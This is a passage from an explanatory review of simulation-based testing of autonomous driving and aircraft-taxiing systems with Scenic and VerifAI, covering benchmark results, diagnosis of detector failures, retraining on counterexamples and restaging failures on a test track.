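The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accident ones. For the common scenarios, a program generator writes a Scenic program from the map, the ego's manoeuvre, and the manoeuvres and positions of the other road users. With up to three other road users there are more than a million combinations, so Chang, Beyazit and colleagues needed a small, representative selection.

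ScenicRules represents each scenario as a list of choices, such as "ego turns right, first car ahead and going straight, second car in the faster lane and turning left". The distance between two scenarios is the number of entries in which they differ. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the scenario furthest from those already chosen. It selected 100 of 1,616 scenarios with two other cars, and 100 of 3,232 with two cars and a pedestrian. Every scenario left out differs from a selected one in at most two entries. Two entries can still change a scenario greatly, for example if the ego turns left instead of going straight and the other car comes from the opposite direction instead of from behind. The *Scenarios* page of the benchmark's documentation lists a third set of 100 with three other cars.

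The near-accident scenarios come from collision reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles publishes about autonomous vehicles. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned a one-paragraph summary of each report into a Scenic program in about 30 seconds. This follows the approach of ScenicNL, which a later section covers. People then corrected the programs, which usually needed only small changes.

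### Results for two driving agents

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues tested two agents in the driving simulator MetaDrive. One is rule-based and follows a given path with a conventional feedback controller. The other is a neural network trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. For each scenario, a bandit sampler chose 30 sets of values, using the methods of the two earlier papers on multi-objective search. At about 20 seconds per run, testing one agent on all 227 scenarios takes about 38 hours on a single simulator.

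| Scenarios | Agent | Runs breaking at least one rule | Average error value | Distinct combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| | PPO | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
| | PPO | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
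| | PPO | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
| | PPO | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

The percentages of 77% to 99% are rates of counterexamples, which are runs that break at least one rule, and not crash rates. A harsh turn or a moment too close to a parked car may be enough. The Waymo car's swerve around the fallen rider would count too. In the near-accident scenarios, even a very good driver may have to break a minor rule, and Chang, Beyazit and colleagues report no human-driver results to show how many violations were avoidable.

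The average error value, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, gives a rough idea of how many runs had serious violations. Scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists use 14 of the rules. If all 14 were strictly ranked, breaking the top rule alone would give an error value of 0.5. An average of 0.127 would then mean that at most about a quarter of the runs broke that rule, although 76.6% broke at least one rule. If several rules shared the top rank, this limit would be higher.

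The error value also changes the comparison between the agents. In the common scenarios, the PPO agent broke rules more often than the rule-based agent and had a slightly higher average error. In the near-accident scenarios, both agents broke a rule in almost every run, but the rule-based agent's average error was about twice as high. That suggests it broke more rules, or more important ones.

The last column of the table shows how varied the failures were, but it overstates the number of separate problems. A car that hits another has usually also broken the rules on clearance and time to collision, so one mistake can appear as several combinations of broken rules. The combinations can still distinguish different mistakes in one scenario. In one program, the ego crosses a junction while an oncoming car turns left. In one run, the ego failed to yield and crashed, breaking the collision, clearance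 and time-to-collision rules. In another, the ego swerved and avoided the crash but left the drivable area and crossed to the wrong side of the road.

An engineer can replace the two agents with her own system. ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems* explains how to wrap a system as a Scenic car that returns throttle, brake and steering at each step. The ScenicRules rulebook is a text file that lists the rules, the groups of equal rank and the pairs in which one rule outranks another. She can therefore change a priority without editing the scenarios or the scoring code.

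## Failures found in neural perception and in the systems that rely on it

To repair a system, an engineer needs to know which rules it broke and what caused the failure. Users of Scenic and VerifAI have traced failures to causes such as the colour of a broken-down car, the shadow of an aircraft and the shape of a junction.

Most of these results date from 2019 to 2023 and concern older networks, such as SqueezeDet, a compact car detector from 2017. The methods for finding the causes of failures still apply to current systems, but the failure rates don't. The developers of Scenic and VerifAI did all of this earlier work themselves, sometimes with partners at NASA or Boeing.

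### A car detector in sunshine and in rain

Fremont and colleagues wrote four general Scenic programs, for scenes with one, two, three and four cars. The programs required only that each car face within 10 degrees of the road's direction, and left positions, time of day and weather at their default distributions. They rendered 1,000 images from each program in Grand Theft Auto V and trained SqueezeDet on all 4,000. They then tested it on 200 new images from the same programs, and on images from two narrower versions, one fixed at noon in sunshine and the other at midnight in rain.

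| Test images | Precision | Recall | Missed cars per 100 | False boxes per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% | 7 | 19 |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% | 6 | 16 |
| Midnight, rainy | 72.8% | 92.8% | 7 | 35 |

The last two columns are calculated from precision and recall. On rainy nights the detector missed about as many cars as usual but drew about twice as many false boxes. A driving system that used it would be more likely to brake for cars that don't exist than to overlook real ones.

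Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set had too few rainy nights, since rain is less likely than sunshine in their default weather distribution. The test cannot confirm this. It also changes the weather and the time of day together, so the drop could come from darkness alone. Two more programs, one for rain at noon and one for a clear midnight, would separate the effects of rain and darkness.

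### Tracing one misread car

In one image from this experiment, the detector drew three boxes for a single car seen from behind at a slight angle. To find out why, Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and rendered 150 images from each. Recall stayed above 98% throughout, so low precision means extra boxes. At 50% precision, the detector drew about two boxes for every car.

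| What the program varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Background | 50.5% |
| Position and angle, slightly, and colour | 62.8% |
| Model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, but close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position close to the camera, and model | 58.6% |
| Any position, same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Any position and any angle | 67.5% |

Changing the car's model and colour helped most, and moving it to other streets helped least. But among cars close to the camera, the model made little difference. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, closeness and viewing angle all contributed to the failure.

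The background mattered more than the first row suggests, at least in combination with other features. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3% on the original street, but only to 61.3% when the street changed too. The researchers then retrained the detector on close cars, as the next section describes.

### Readable rules for when a detector fails

Tracing a failure by hand takes several rounds of guessing and testing. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, automated much of the process. Their method turns a Scenic program into a narrower one that mostly produces failures, or mostly successes. It works in four steps:

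1. Sample scenes from the program, render them and run the detector.
2. Label each image correct or incorrect, using the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An image counts as correct if its score is above 0.8.
3. Extract a rule that predicts the label from features of the scene, such as a car's distance, model and colour.
4. Add the rule to the program and generate new images to see whether the failure rate rises.

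For the third step, Kim and colleagues compared two methods. Decision trees split all the scenes by one feature at a time. The anchors method starts from a single example and looks for conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same for similar examples. It needs a great many predictions, and rendering an image for each would take too long, so the researchers applied it to a random forest, a simpler model they had trained to predict the label directly from the scene features. Adding information about which neurons in one layer were active helped most with rules for predicting success.

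They tested the method on SqueezeDet, which they had trained on 10,000 other images from the same game. Each of four scenarios supplied 950 images for finding rules and 950 for testing them. For the failure rules, Kim and colleagues also generated 500 new images from each narrowed program:

| Scenario | Failures, original program | Failures, with rule | Main conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
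| Car sticking out over a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | car within 8.84 m, one particular model |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | nearer car within 11.3 m |
| Three cars merging, low sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | before 8 am, neutral weather, certain headings and colours |
| Nearest car cutting in, four cars in total | 10.4% | 57.3% | exact models of three cars, narrow colour ranges |

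The rules for success raised the share of correct images from 65.3% to 89.4% in the traffic-island scenario and by 7 to 18 percentage points in the others.

Two of the failure rules make sense to a reader. In the traffic-island scenario, the detector failed on close cars, as it did when Fremont and colleagues traced the misread car. In the merging scenario, it failed early in the morning, when the sun shone into the camera. The researchers had picked the location because the sun would do this.

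The rule for the last scenario explains much less. If the models and colours are drawn evenly from their full ranges, only about one scene in 180,000 satisfies it, whereas the detector failed on about one in ten, so the rule leaves nearly all the failures unexplained. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their failure rules covered few of the failures in the test images, and in some cases none.

The labels in that scenario are also lenient. If the detector draws no false boxes but misses one of the four cars, even the one cutting in, precision is 100%, recall is 75% and the F1 score is 0.86, so the image counts as correct.

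The rules could not express the causes of some failures. Grand Theft Auto V placed pedestrians near the camera although the programs contained none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues think this is why the junction rule worked less well. They also kept the camera's location and heading fixed in every scenario, which limits where their rules are useful. For example, their success rule for the traffic island, "x coordinate at least −198.1", means "more than 11 m away" only at that spot.

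### An orange car behind traffic cones

A detector's mistakes become dangerous when a vehicle acts on them. In VerifAI's cones scenario, described earlier, a network based on SqueezeDet estimated the distances, and a line detector built from conventional computer vision kept the ego in its lane. The specification required the ego to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot when changing lanes. The active samplers varied the positions and orientations of all the objects, as well as colour, speed and reaction time.

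Dreossi and colleagues found that the network could not detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the ego vehicle changed lanes too late and hit that car.

The paper does not report how many runs this search used, so the result is a single crash without a failure rate. It also does not describe repeating the run with a car of another colour. If the network found the cones in front of a blue car, with everything else unchanged, that would confirm that the car's colour caused the failure.

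### A junction without perception

Closed-loop failures can also occur when perception is perfect. Fremont and colleagues tested an example driving agent included with CARLA. The agent has a planner and a controller but no perception component, so the study is about decisions, not neural networks.

In their Scenic program, the ego approaches a four-way junction to turn right. Its light turns green, but a crossing car runs the red light. The program varied three things:

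- the distance between the two cars at which the light changed, from 10 to 30 m
- the crossing car's speed, from 5 to 12 m/s
- the junction, chosen at random from all the four-way junctions on the map.

The specification required the cars to stay more than 5 m apart at all times. The researchers used the same program to run 2,000 simulations on each of two CARLA maps. The agent violated the specification in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other. With that many runs, the random error on each figure is about one percentage point, so the difference between the maps is probably not due to chance.

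The distance at which the light changed had the largest effect, and most violations occurred between 15 and 25 m. This is probably because the crossing car has passed before the ego moves off if the light changes later, and the ego has finished turning before the crossing car arrives if it changes earlier.

Failures also depended on the shape of the junction. They were most common where the roads had four lanes and the turning radius was about 6.5 m. When Fremont and colleagues tested such junctions again, they saw the two cars merge into the same lane at the same time. The overall failure rate therefore depends on how many junctions of this shape the map contains.

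Members of the same group also tested Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system, in simulation and on a track. A later section covers these tests.

### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

The most thorough of these studies concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a hand-written controller steers using those estimates. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested the system in the flight simulator X-Plane and reported the results in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Boeing gave the Berkeley team the system without describing the training images, so the testers could not target known gaps in the training data.

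**The test.** Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The Scenic program started it up to 8 m to either side, so the researchers used a weaker condition:

F<sub>[0,10]</sub> G (|*e*| ≤ 1.5)

where *e* is the distance from the centreline in metres and F stands for "eventually". The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m during the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

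The program also varied the aircraft's position along the runway by up to 2,000 m, its angle by up to 30 degrees, the time of day from 6 am to 6 pm, and the weather. In two thirds of the runs there was no rain, and any of six cloud types could occur. In the others, the program set the rain intensity between 25% and 100% and used only clouds that can produce rain.

Over more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the condition in 55.2%, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway entirely.

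Because there were only six features, Fremont and colleagues could look for the causes of the failures by plotting the robustness value against each feature instead of using VerifAI's automatic analysis. Three patterns stood out.

TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning, a failure attributed to dim light. The aircraft also veered off when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and in the images the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings. That stretch contains 7.5% of the starting positions, so it may account for most of the runs that left the runway.

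The third pattern was harder to explain because performance went up and down irregularly on cloudless afternoons, when the images were bright and clear. When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they wrote a program that fixed the weather and varied only the time, using Halton sampling to spread the times evenly. The fluctuations appeared with shadows on and disappeared when shadows were switched off in X-Plane.

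Fremont and colleagues also checked whether the network or the controller had caused the failures. They replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle and repeated the failed runs. Every run then met the condition, so the network's errors had caused all of the failures.

To repair the network, the researchers retrained it on new images, keeping the training set the same size. They sampled most of the new sets from the program they had used for testing.

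| Training images | Runs meeting the condition | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original recipe | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on the general scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the network still failed at the crossing. For the last row, the researchers changed the program so that half of the images, instead of a fifth, came from between 1,200 and 1,600 m. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the crossing, although it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. This network did worse than the two general versions on the rest of the runway, perhaps because its training set contained fewer images from there.

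They wrote that last program by hand after studying the plots, but VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler could have found much the same distribution. After about 1,200 runs with the randomly retrained network, the sampler assigned about 79% of its probability to starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5% to the first 200 m.

Training on more images of a weak spot did not always help. In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues started from the randomly retrained network, added 20% more images and continued training. With more general scenes, 85% of runs met the condition. Scenes from the sampler's learned distribution gave 82%, no better than before, and scenes from the crossing alone lowered the figure to 73%.

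These percentages apply to one runway in one simulator, and the same program supplied both the training scenes and the tests. The researchers consider a failure rate of 14% far too high for a safety-critical system and note that TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment. The diagnosis supports the method more strongly than the repair does, because the researchers confirmed two of the diagnosis's main conclusions by changing one thing and rerunning the test.

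### Tests since 2025

Ito and Azumi, who did not develop Scenic, tested Autoware, a much more complete system that detects objects with laser scanners and cameras, plans a path and controls the vehicle. Their Scenic program sent it into a junction where buildings blocked the view and a crossing vehicle ignored its signal. Autoware used only its own sensors in half of the runs. In the other half, which used the same random seeds, it also received data from a Dynamic Map, a service that collects the positions of road users from roadside sensors and sends them to vehicles by radio.

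| Outcome | Own sensors only (50 runs) | With map data (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 39 | 20 |
| No collision, but less than 3 seconds from one | 7 | 28 |
| Neither | 4 | 2 |

The drop in collisions is too large to be chance, even with only 50 runs in each group. But nearly every run without a collision was a near miss, and in the other two, Autoware failed to reach its destination in time. Ito and Azumi attribute these timeouts to more cautious driving.

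The map data came straight from the simulator, with exact positions and no delays or lost messages, so a real service would probably help less. The experiment also doesn't show how good Autoware's detectors are, since no sensor on the car can see through a building.

Perfect information removed about half of the collisions here, whereas it removed every failure in the taxiing study. Ito and Azumi blame most of the remaining collisions on the scripted vehicles, which never gave way. In several runs, Autoware slowed down for a distant vehicle shown on the map, and a nearer vehicle then drove into the junction from the side and hit the car Autoware was driving. A human driver in the nearer vehicle might have braked, so some of these collisions may be the fault of the scenario program rather than Autoware.

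The number of runs was small partly because the simulation is slow. In a separate test with one to 16 other vehicles, the simulation ran at 0.2 to 0.4 times real speed, and each run took between 100 and 155 seconds. Generating the scene with Scenic took less than 0.1 seconds of that. Ito and Azumi also had to restart the simulator and Autoware between runs. At that rate, 4,000 runs like those of the taxiing study would take at least four and a half days on one machine.

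Chang and colleagues point out that Scenic can test a single component, such as perception or planning, as well as an end-to-end driving system, in which one learned model does the whole job. They used their own benchmark to test a learned driving policy in 2026, but published studies that use Scenic to test current end-to-end models with camera input, or learned robot policies, still seem scarce. The detailed diagnoses of neural perception are therefore still those of SqueezeDet and TaxiNet.

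Work on drones has so far produced methods more than bug reports. *ScenicProver* (2025) uses a Scenic program of a drone flying through a corridor to gather evidence that the drone is safe. It divides the system into components and gives each a contract, a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. One contract, for the drone's actuators, assumes a crosswind of at most 5 in the simulator's units. Some contracts are supported by a proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and others by simulations sampled from the Scenic program.

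Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026), in *AutonomyLens*, argue that Scenic and OpenSCENARIO suit settings with clear rules, such as roads, better than open environments. A drone has to cope with gusts of wind, lost satellite signals, foliage and animals, which they find difficult to express in existing scenario languages. Part of the difficulty comes from the simulators, which they also criticise. Scenic can randomise any parameter that a simulator exposes, such as the rain and clouds in the taxiing study or the crosswind in the drone corridor, but no scenario program can test for a gust that builds up during a flight if the simulator can't model one. Agrawal and colleagues propose using language models to translate a mission description into simulator commands and to suggest follow-up tests after a failure. Their design is at an early stage, and they have not yet published any test results.

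## Retraining on counterexamples

An engineer can add a simulated counterexample to the training set without labelling it by hand. But in the taxiing study, extra images of the runway crossing made the network worse, so whether retraining helps depends on which counterexamples she adds and what they replace.

### The augmentation loop

Ordinary data augmentation flips, crops or blurs existing training images. The labels stay valid, but the changes take no account of what the network already gets right. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, proposed adding only images that the network gets wrong:

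1. Train the network on an initial set of images.
2. Sample a point in the semantic feature space and render it as a picture.
3. Run the network. The picture is a counterexample if precision or recall on it is below 75%.
4. Add each counterexample to an augmentation set, and its features to the error table.
5. Use patterns in the table to steer the sampler, and repeat from step 2 until the set is large enough.
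6. Retrain on the original images plus the augmentation set, then start again with the new network.

Dreossi and colleagues generated their pictures with a program that pastes cars onto road backgrounds and scales them to fit the perspective. Its feature space has 14 dimensions: the background, the models of up to three cars, two coordinates for each car, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The retraining loop tests the detector alone, so some of its counterexamples might never affect a vehicle. They left retraining on closed-loop failures to future work.

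The error table also records features that the sampler does not set directly, such as a car's colour or whether the road runs through a forest. In one set of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. Dreossi and colleagues concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. But those 13 are under 3% of the set, and they don't say how often the same combination occurred in pictures the detector got right.

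When Dreossi and colleagues built the method into VerifAI, they used three ways to choose the new training images:

- **Random rows** from the error table, which are as varied as the failures themselves.
- **Nearest rows**, the *k* rows most similar to each other, which concentrate on one kind of failure.
- **Principal components**, which show how the failures vary and guide the generation of new pictures.

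The third method is easy to misread. If a detector fails in dim pictures wherever the nearest car stands, the failures vary widely in position and little in brightness. When all features use the same scale, position gets a large weight in the first principal component and brightness a small one, so a small weight can indicate the feature that matters. The 2018 paper states this rule but does not follow it when it reports weights of 0.74 for the first car's lateral position, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast, and concludes that the detector is sensitive to these three features. A later analysis in the same paper follows the rule.

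*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current counterpart of error-table analysis. The tool starts from a plain-language requirement and a set of images that satisfy it. It searches for realistic variations on which the network fails, using earlier results to guide the search, and returns test images and readable concepts that describe the failures.

### Comparison with standard augmentation

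Dreossi and colleagues trained the car detector SqueezeDet on 1,500 generated pictures. It reached 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall on 750 others, and only about one random picture in 100 was a counterexample. For each of four sampling methods, they then generated 1,500 counterexamples, added half to the training set and kept the other half for testing. For standard augmentation, they cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original pictures. These are the results on a test set of counterexamples from all four methods, averaged over five experiments:

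| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred pictures | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples, random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples, random but kept apart in the feature space | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples, Halton sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |

The test favours the counterexample methods because it contains only pictures that the original detector got wrong, so that detector's score is low by construction. A second detector trained on the same 1,500 pictures from a different random start would fail on partly different pictures, so it would probably also score higher than the original.

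The experiment also has no control with 750 fresh random pictures. About one random picture in 100 is a failure, so finding 750 failures by random sampling means rendering and checking about 73,000 pictures. These all come already labeled, so the engineer could train on all of them instead. Selecting the failures makes sense if training takes much more compute than rendering.

Dreossi and colleagues used the error table to limit the generator to combinations that recurred among the failures. The generator then found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 pictures, compared with 103 for random sampling and 287 for Halton sampling. Retraining on 250 pictures from this search gave 76.6% precision and 88.1% recall on the mixed test set, almost the same as retraining on 750 random counterexamples.

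### Overlapping cars

Fremont and colleagues kept the training set the same size and changed what was in it. They started with 5,000 images from *Driving in the Matrix*, a dataset of screenshots that another group had collected while the computer drove around in Grand Theft Auto V. SqueezeDet's precision was about ten points lower when one car partly hid another. In simplified form, their Scenic program for such scenes is:

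```
ego = Car
nearer = Car visible
side = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(1.25, 2.75)
Car beyond nearer by (side, Range(4, 10))
```

From the camera's viewpoint, the farther car stands 4 to 10 m behind the nearer one and up to 2.75 m to one side, so part of it shows. The full program also turns each car by up to 10 degrees from the road's direction. Fremont and colleagues replaced 250 of the 5,000 screenshots with images from this program. They trained the detector eight times on each kind of training set, with a new random selection of screenshots each time.

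| Training images | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars | Precision, ordinary images | Recall, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 screenshots | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 |
| 4,750 screenshots, 250 overlapping | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points, and performance on ordinary images did not change. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the eight runs, the standard error of that gain is

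√(6.1²/8 + 3.2²/8) ≈ 2.4 points

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in 100. The evidence is moderate, and the true gain could be from about 1 to 11 points. The gain in recall, 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.7, could easily be due to chance.

The result is clearer in average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. Fremont and colleagues report that it rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2 on overlapping cars, a difference of more than four standard errors.

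The gain may also reflect the detector learning the style of the program, as well as the overlap, because the 250 new images came from the same program as the test images and always showed two cars, whereas the screenshots could show many. A second experiment addresses this by drawing its ordinary images from a general two-car Scenic program. The detector trained only on those images again did much worse on overlapping cars, this time in recall. Increasing the share of overlapping cars in the training set greatly improved recall, with almost no change on ordinary images.

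The labels required no manual work, but the images did. Fremont and colleagues had only an approximate map of the game world, so some scenes put cars on pavements or central reservations, and they removed those images by hand.

### One car detected as three

The same group also tried to repair the detector that had drawn three boxes around one car. Results from the variant programs in the previous section suggested that the car's closeness, viewing angle and model contributed to the error. A ninth program kept the car close and the viewing angle fixed. Precision was 52.4%, compared with 58.9% for the same angle at any distance. This supports closeness as a cause, but the evidence is tentative because the gap is only about six points and each program had 150 images.

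Since the car model mattered little among close cars, Fremont and colleagues did not fix it in the programs they wrote for retraining. One program produced single cars close to the camera, and the other also required a shallow viewing angle. They replaced 400 one-car images, 10% of the training set, with images from one program or the other. For comparison, they replaced them with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misread image. They tested each detector on 400 images from the original general programs. The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

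| Replacement for the 400 images | Precision | Recall | False boxes per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% | 19 |
| Altered copies of the misread image | 78.7% | 92.1% | 25 |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% | 13 |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% | 18 |

The copies all show one car on one street in the same light, so a network can fit them by memorising that picture. They also replace 400 varied images from which it could have learned about cars in general. The close-car program keeps the property that seemed to cause the failure and varies the rest, including the car's model and colour, the street, the weather and the time of day. To fit those images, the network has to handle many kinds of close cars. Fremont and colleagues suspect that the shallow-angle program did less well because the network overfitted to the program's narrow range of angles.

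Copies of a single image are a weak version of standard augmentation, though. When Dreossi and colleagues altered pictures from across the whole training set, precision rose by about five points. Fremont and colleagues also give one figure per row, with no measure of spread. Precision in the overlapping-car experiment had standard deviations of two to six points, so the 4.5-point gain over the original data could be partly noise. The 8.7-point gap between close cars and copies is harder to explain as noise. Fremont and colleagues don't report whether the retrained detector drew a single box on the original image.

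### Overfitting and forgetting

Cross-entropy sampling concentrates on a few kinds of failure, so a detector retrained on its counterexamples may do worse on other kinds. In the 2018 comparison, the detector retrained this way had 61.4% precision on failures of the same kind, which was the best or within a point of the best. But its recall on the mixed test set was almost ten points below that of the other retrained detectors.

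Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, ran the kind of control that the 2018 study lacked. The task was to classify simple shapes, and Sarkar built two flaws into the training set: each shape appeared only at certain horizontal positions, and most orientations were missing. Accuracy on balanced images was 49.9%. Sarkar varied the scene factors systematically, found both flaws, and retrained on 3,000 images aimed at them, which raised accuracy to 79.0%. Images sampled evenly from the full range of scenes gave higher accuracy, 82.4% and 85.1% in two versions. Sarkar treats these results as ideal reference points because they assume access to balanced data. A general scenario program can supply such data, so sampling scenes evenly is a realistic alternative for its users.

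Other studies favour training on hard cases. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) generated mainly challenging images and got better results with far fewer training samples. *RePair* (2026) applies a similar idea to image search. When a search for someone playing chess alone returns a picture of several players, the method edits only the number of players and trains on both pictures as a pair. It beat methods that ignore the model's errors, with 26% to 75% fewer synthetic samples.

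The difference may be due to how rare the failures are. Most orientations were missing from Sarkar's training set, so almost any random image helped fill the gap. If one scene in 100 fails, 750 random scenes contain only about seven or eight failures.

A high failure rate also doesn't guarantee that more data will help. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, group similar driving scenes into clusters. In the first round, their method adds more synthetic scenes to the clusters where the driving model scores worst, which is similar to using an error table. From the second round on, it estimates how each cluster's score responds to extra data and shifts the training mixture towards the clusters where extra data raises the overall score. On a benchmark of real driving, this beat adding synthetic scenes without guidance and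 used fewer of them.

Retraining can also bring old failures back. Dreossi and colleagues ran their loop for three rounds, and precision on ordinary pictures never fell below 98%. The best detector from the second round had 86.5% precision on the failures found in the first. All four detectors from the third round had only 71.1% to 83.8% on those failures, although the training set still contained earlier counterexamples. An engineer should therefore keep a test set from every round and rerun all of them.

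The search for new failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the increasing search time as an informal measure of growing assurance. This measure applies only to the pictures their generator can produce.

Forgetting also affects current driving models, which often start from large networks trained on general images and text. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning these models on driving data erodes their general knowledge and can make them overlook unusual obstacles. Models fine-tuned on one dataset did significantly worse than models fine-tuned on the same amount of data from many sources. In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), retraining a driving model's whole planner on hard cases with reinforcement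 learning avoided collisions but made the car overly cautious. Putting the new skills into small added modules reduced forgetting by 41% compared with retraining the whole planner.

### Gains on real images

Dreossi and colleagues deliberately used one image generator for training, testing and counterexamples. Fremont and colleagues trained and tested on images from one game, and the taxiing study used one flight simulator throughout. None of these retraining experiments measured performance on real images. A detector can improve on simulated images by learning how the simulator draws cars.

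The choice of test set can reverse a conclusion about which mixture of training data works best. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) trained detectors on different mixtures of simulated and real data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. On a validation set that was 47% simulated, balanced mixtures did best, and performance dropped sharply when the training data were mostly real. On fully real test sets, performance rose steadily with the share of real training data.

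The simulator matters as well. *RealDriveSim* (2025) compared detectors trained only on synthetic images and tested on real street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Their mean average precision ranged from 9.9% to 48.6%, depending on the synthetic dataset. The highest figure came from the dataset that the paper introduces.

Targeted synthetic data can still help with rare objects when most of the training set is real. *SynthDrive* (2025) added 20% synthetic data to nuScenes, a real driving dataset. Mean average precision rose by 2.1%, and the score for motorcycles, which are scarce in the real data, rose by 4.0%. This is the closest recent parallel to the overlapping-car experiment, which used screenshots instead of real images.

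The best share of synthetic data varies widely between studies. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) found one synthetic image for every two real ones to be best. A higher share made its detectors worse, and the effect was larger for some network designs than others. The paper also cites earlier work in which accuracy peaked at four synthetic images for every real one. In *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), which detects bubbles in automated laboratories, replacing up to 25% of the real training images with synthetic ones made essentially no difference, but training on synthetic images alone markedly reduced performance.

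The kind of synthetic image used in training also affects which real images a detector improves on. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), a study of pallet detection, partly realistic scenes helped most on real images similar to the training data, and random scenes helped most on unfamiliar ones. For a scenario program, this suggests using narrow, realistic parameter ranges if the cameras will see familiar streets, and wider ranges if they won't.

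## Do simulated failures happen in the real world?

Most of the retraining experiments took place entirely in one simulator, so they could not show whether the same failures happen in the real world. Researchers have checked this by restaging simulated failures on a test track and by searching recorded driving data for the same situations.

### Restaging failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020) tested Baidu's driving system Apollo 3.5 in simulation and then in a real Lincoln saloon at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They drove around the site with laser scanners and cameras, built a textured 3D model of its streets, and loaded it into the simulator LGSVL. LG Electronics developed the simulator, and some LG staff were co-authors of the paper.

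In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. The program fixes both starting positions and has the pedestrian walk in a straight line at 1 m/s. It varies only three numbers. In current Scenic syntax, with a fixed point `start` and a hand-written behaviour, the pedestrian would look like this:

```
new Pedestrian at start,
    facing 90 deg relative to roadDirection,
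    with behavior CrossWithPause(delay=Range(7, 15),
        walk=Range(4, 7), pause=Range(1, 3))
```

The pedestrian starts walking 7 to 15 seconds into the run, covers 4 to 7 m and pauses for 1 to 3 seconds. The specification is G (*dist* > 2.5), where *dist* is the distance in metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper and 0.95 m from each side, so a run violates the specification if the pedestrian is 40 cm in front of the bumper or 1.5 m from the door.

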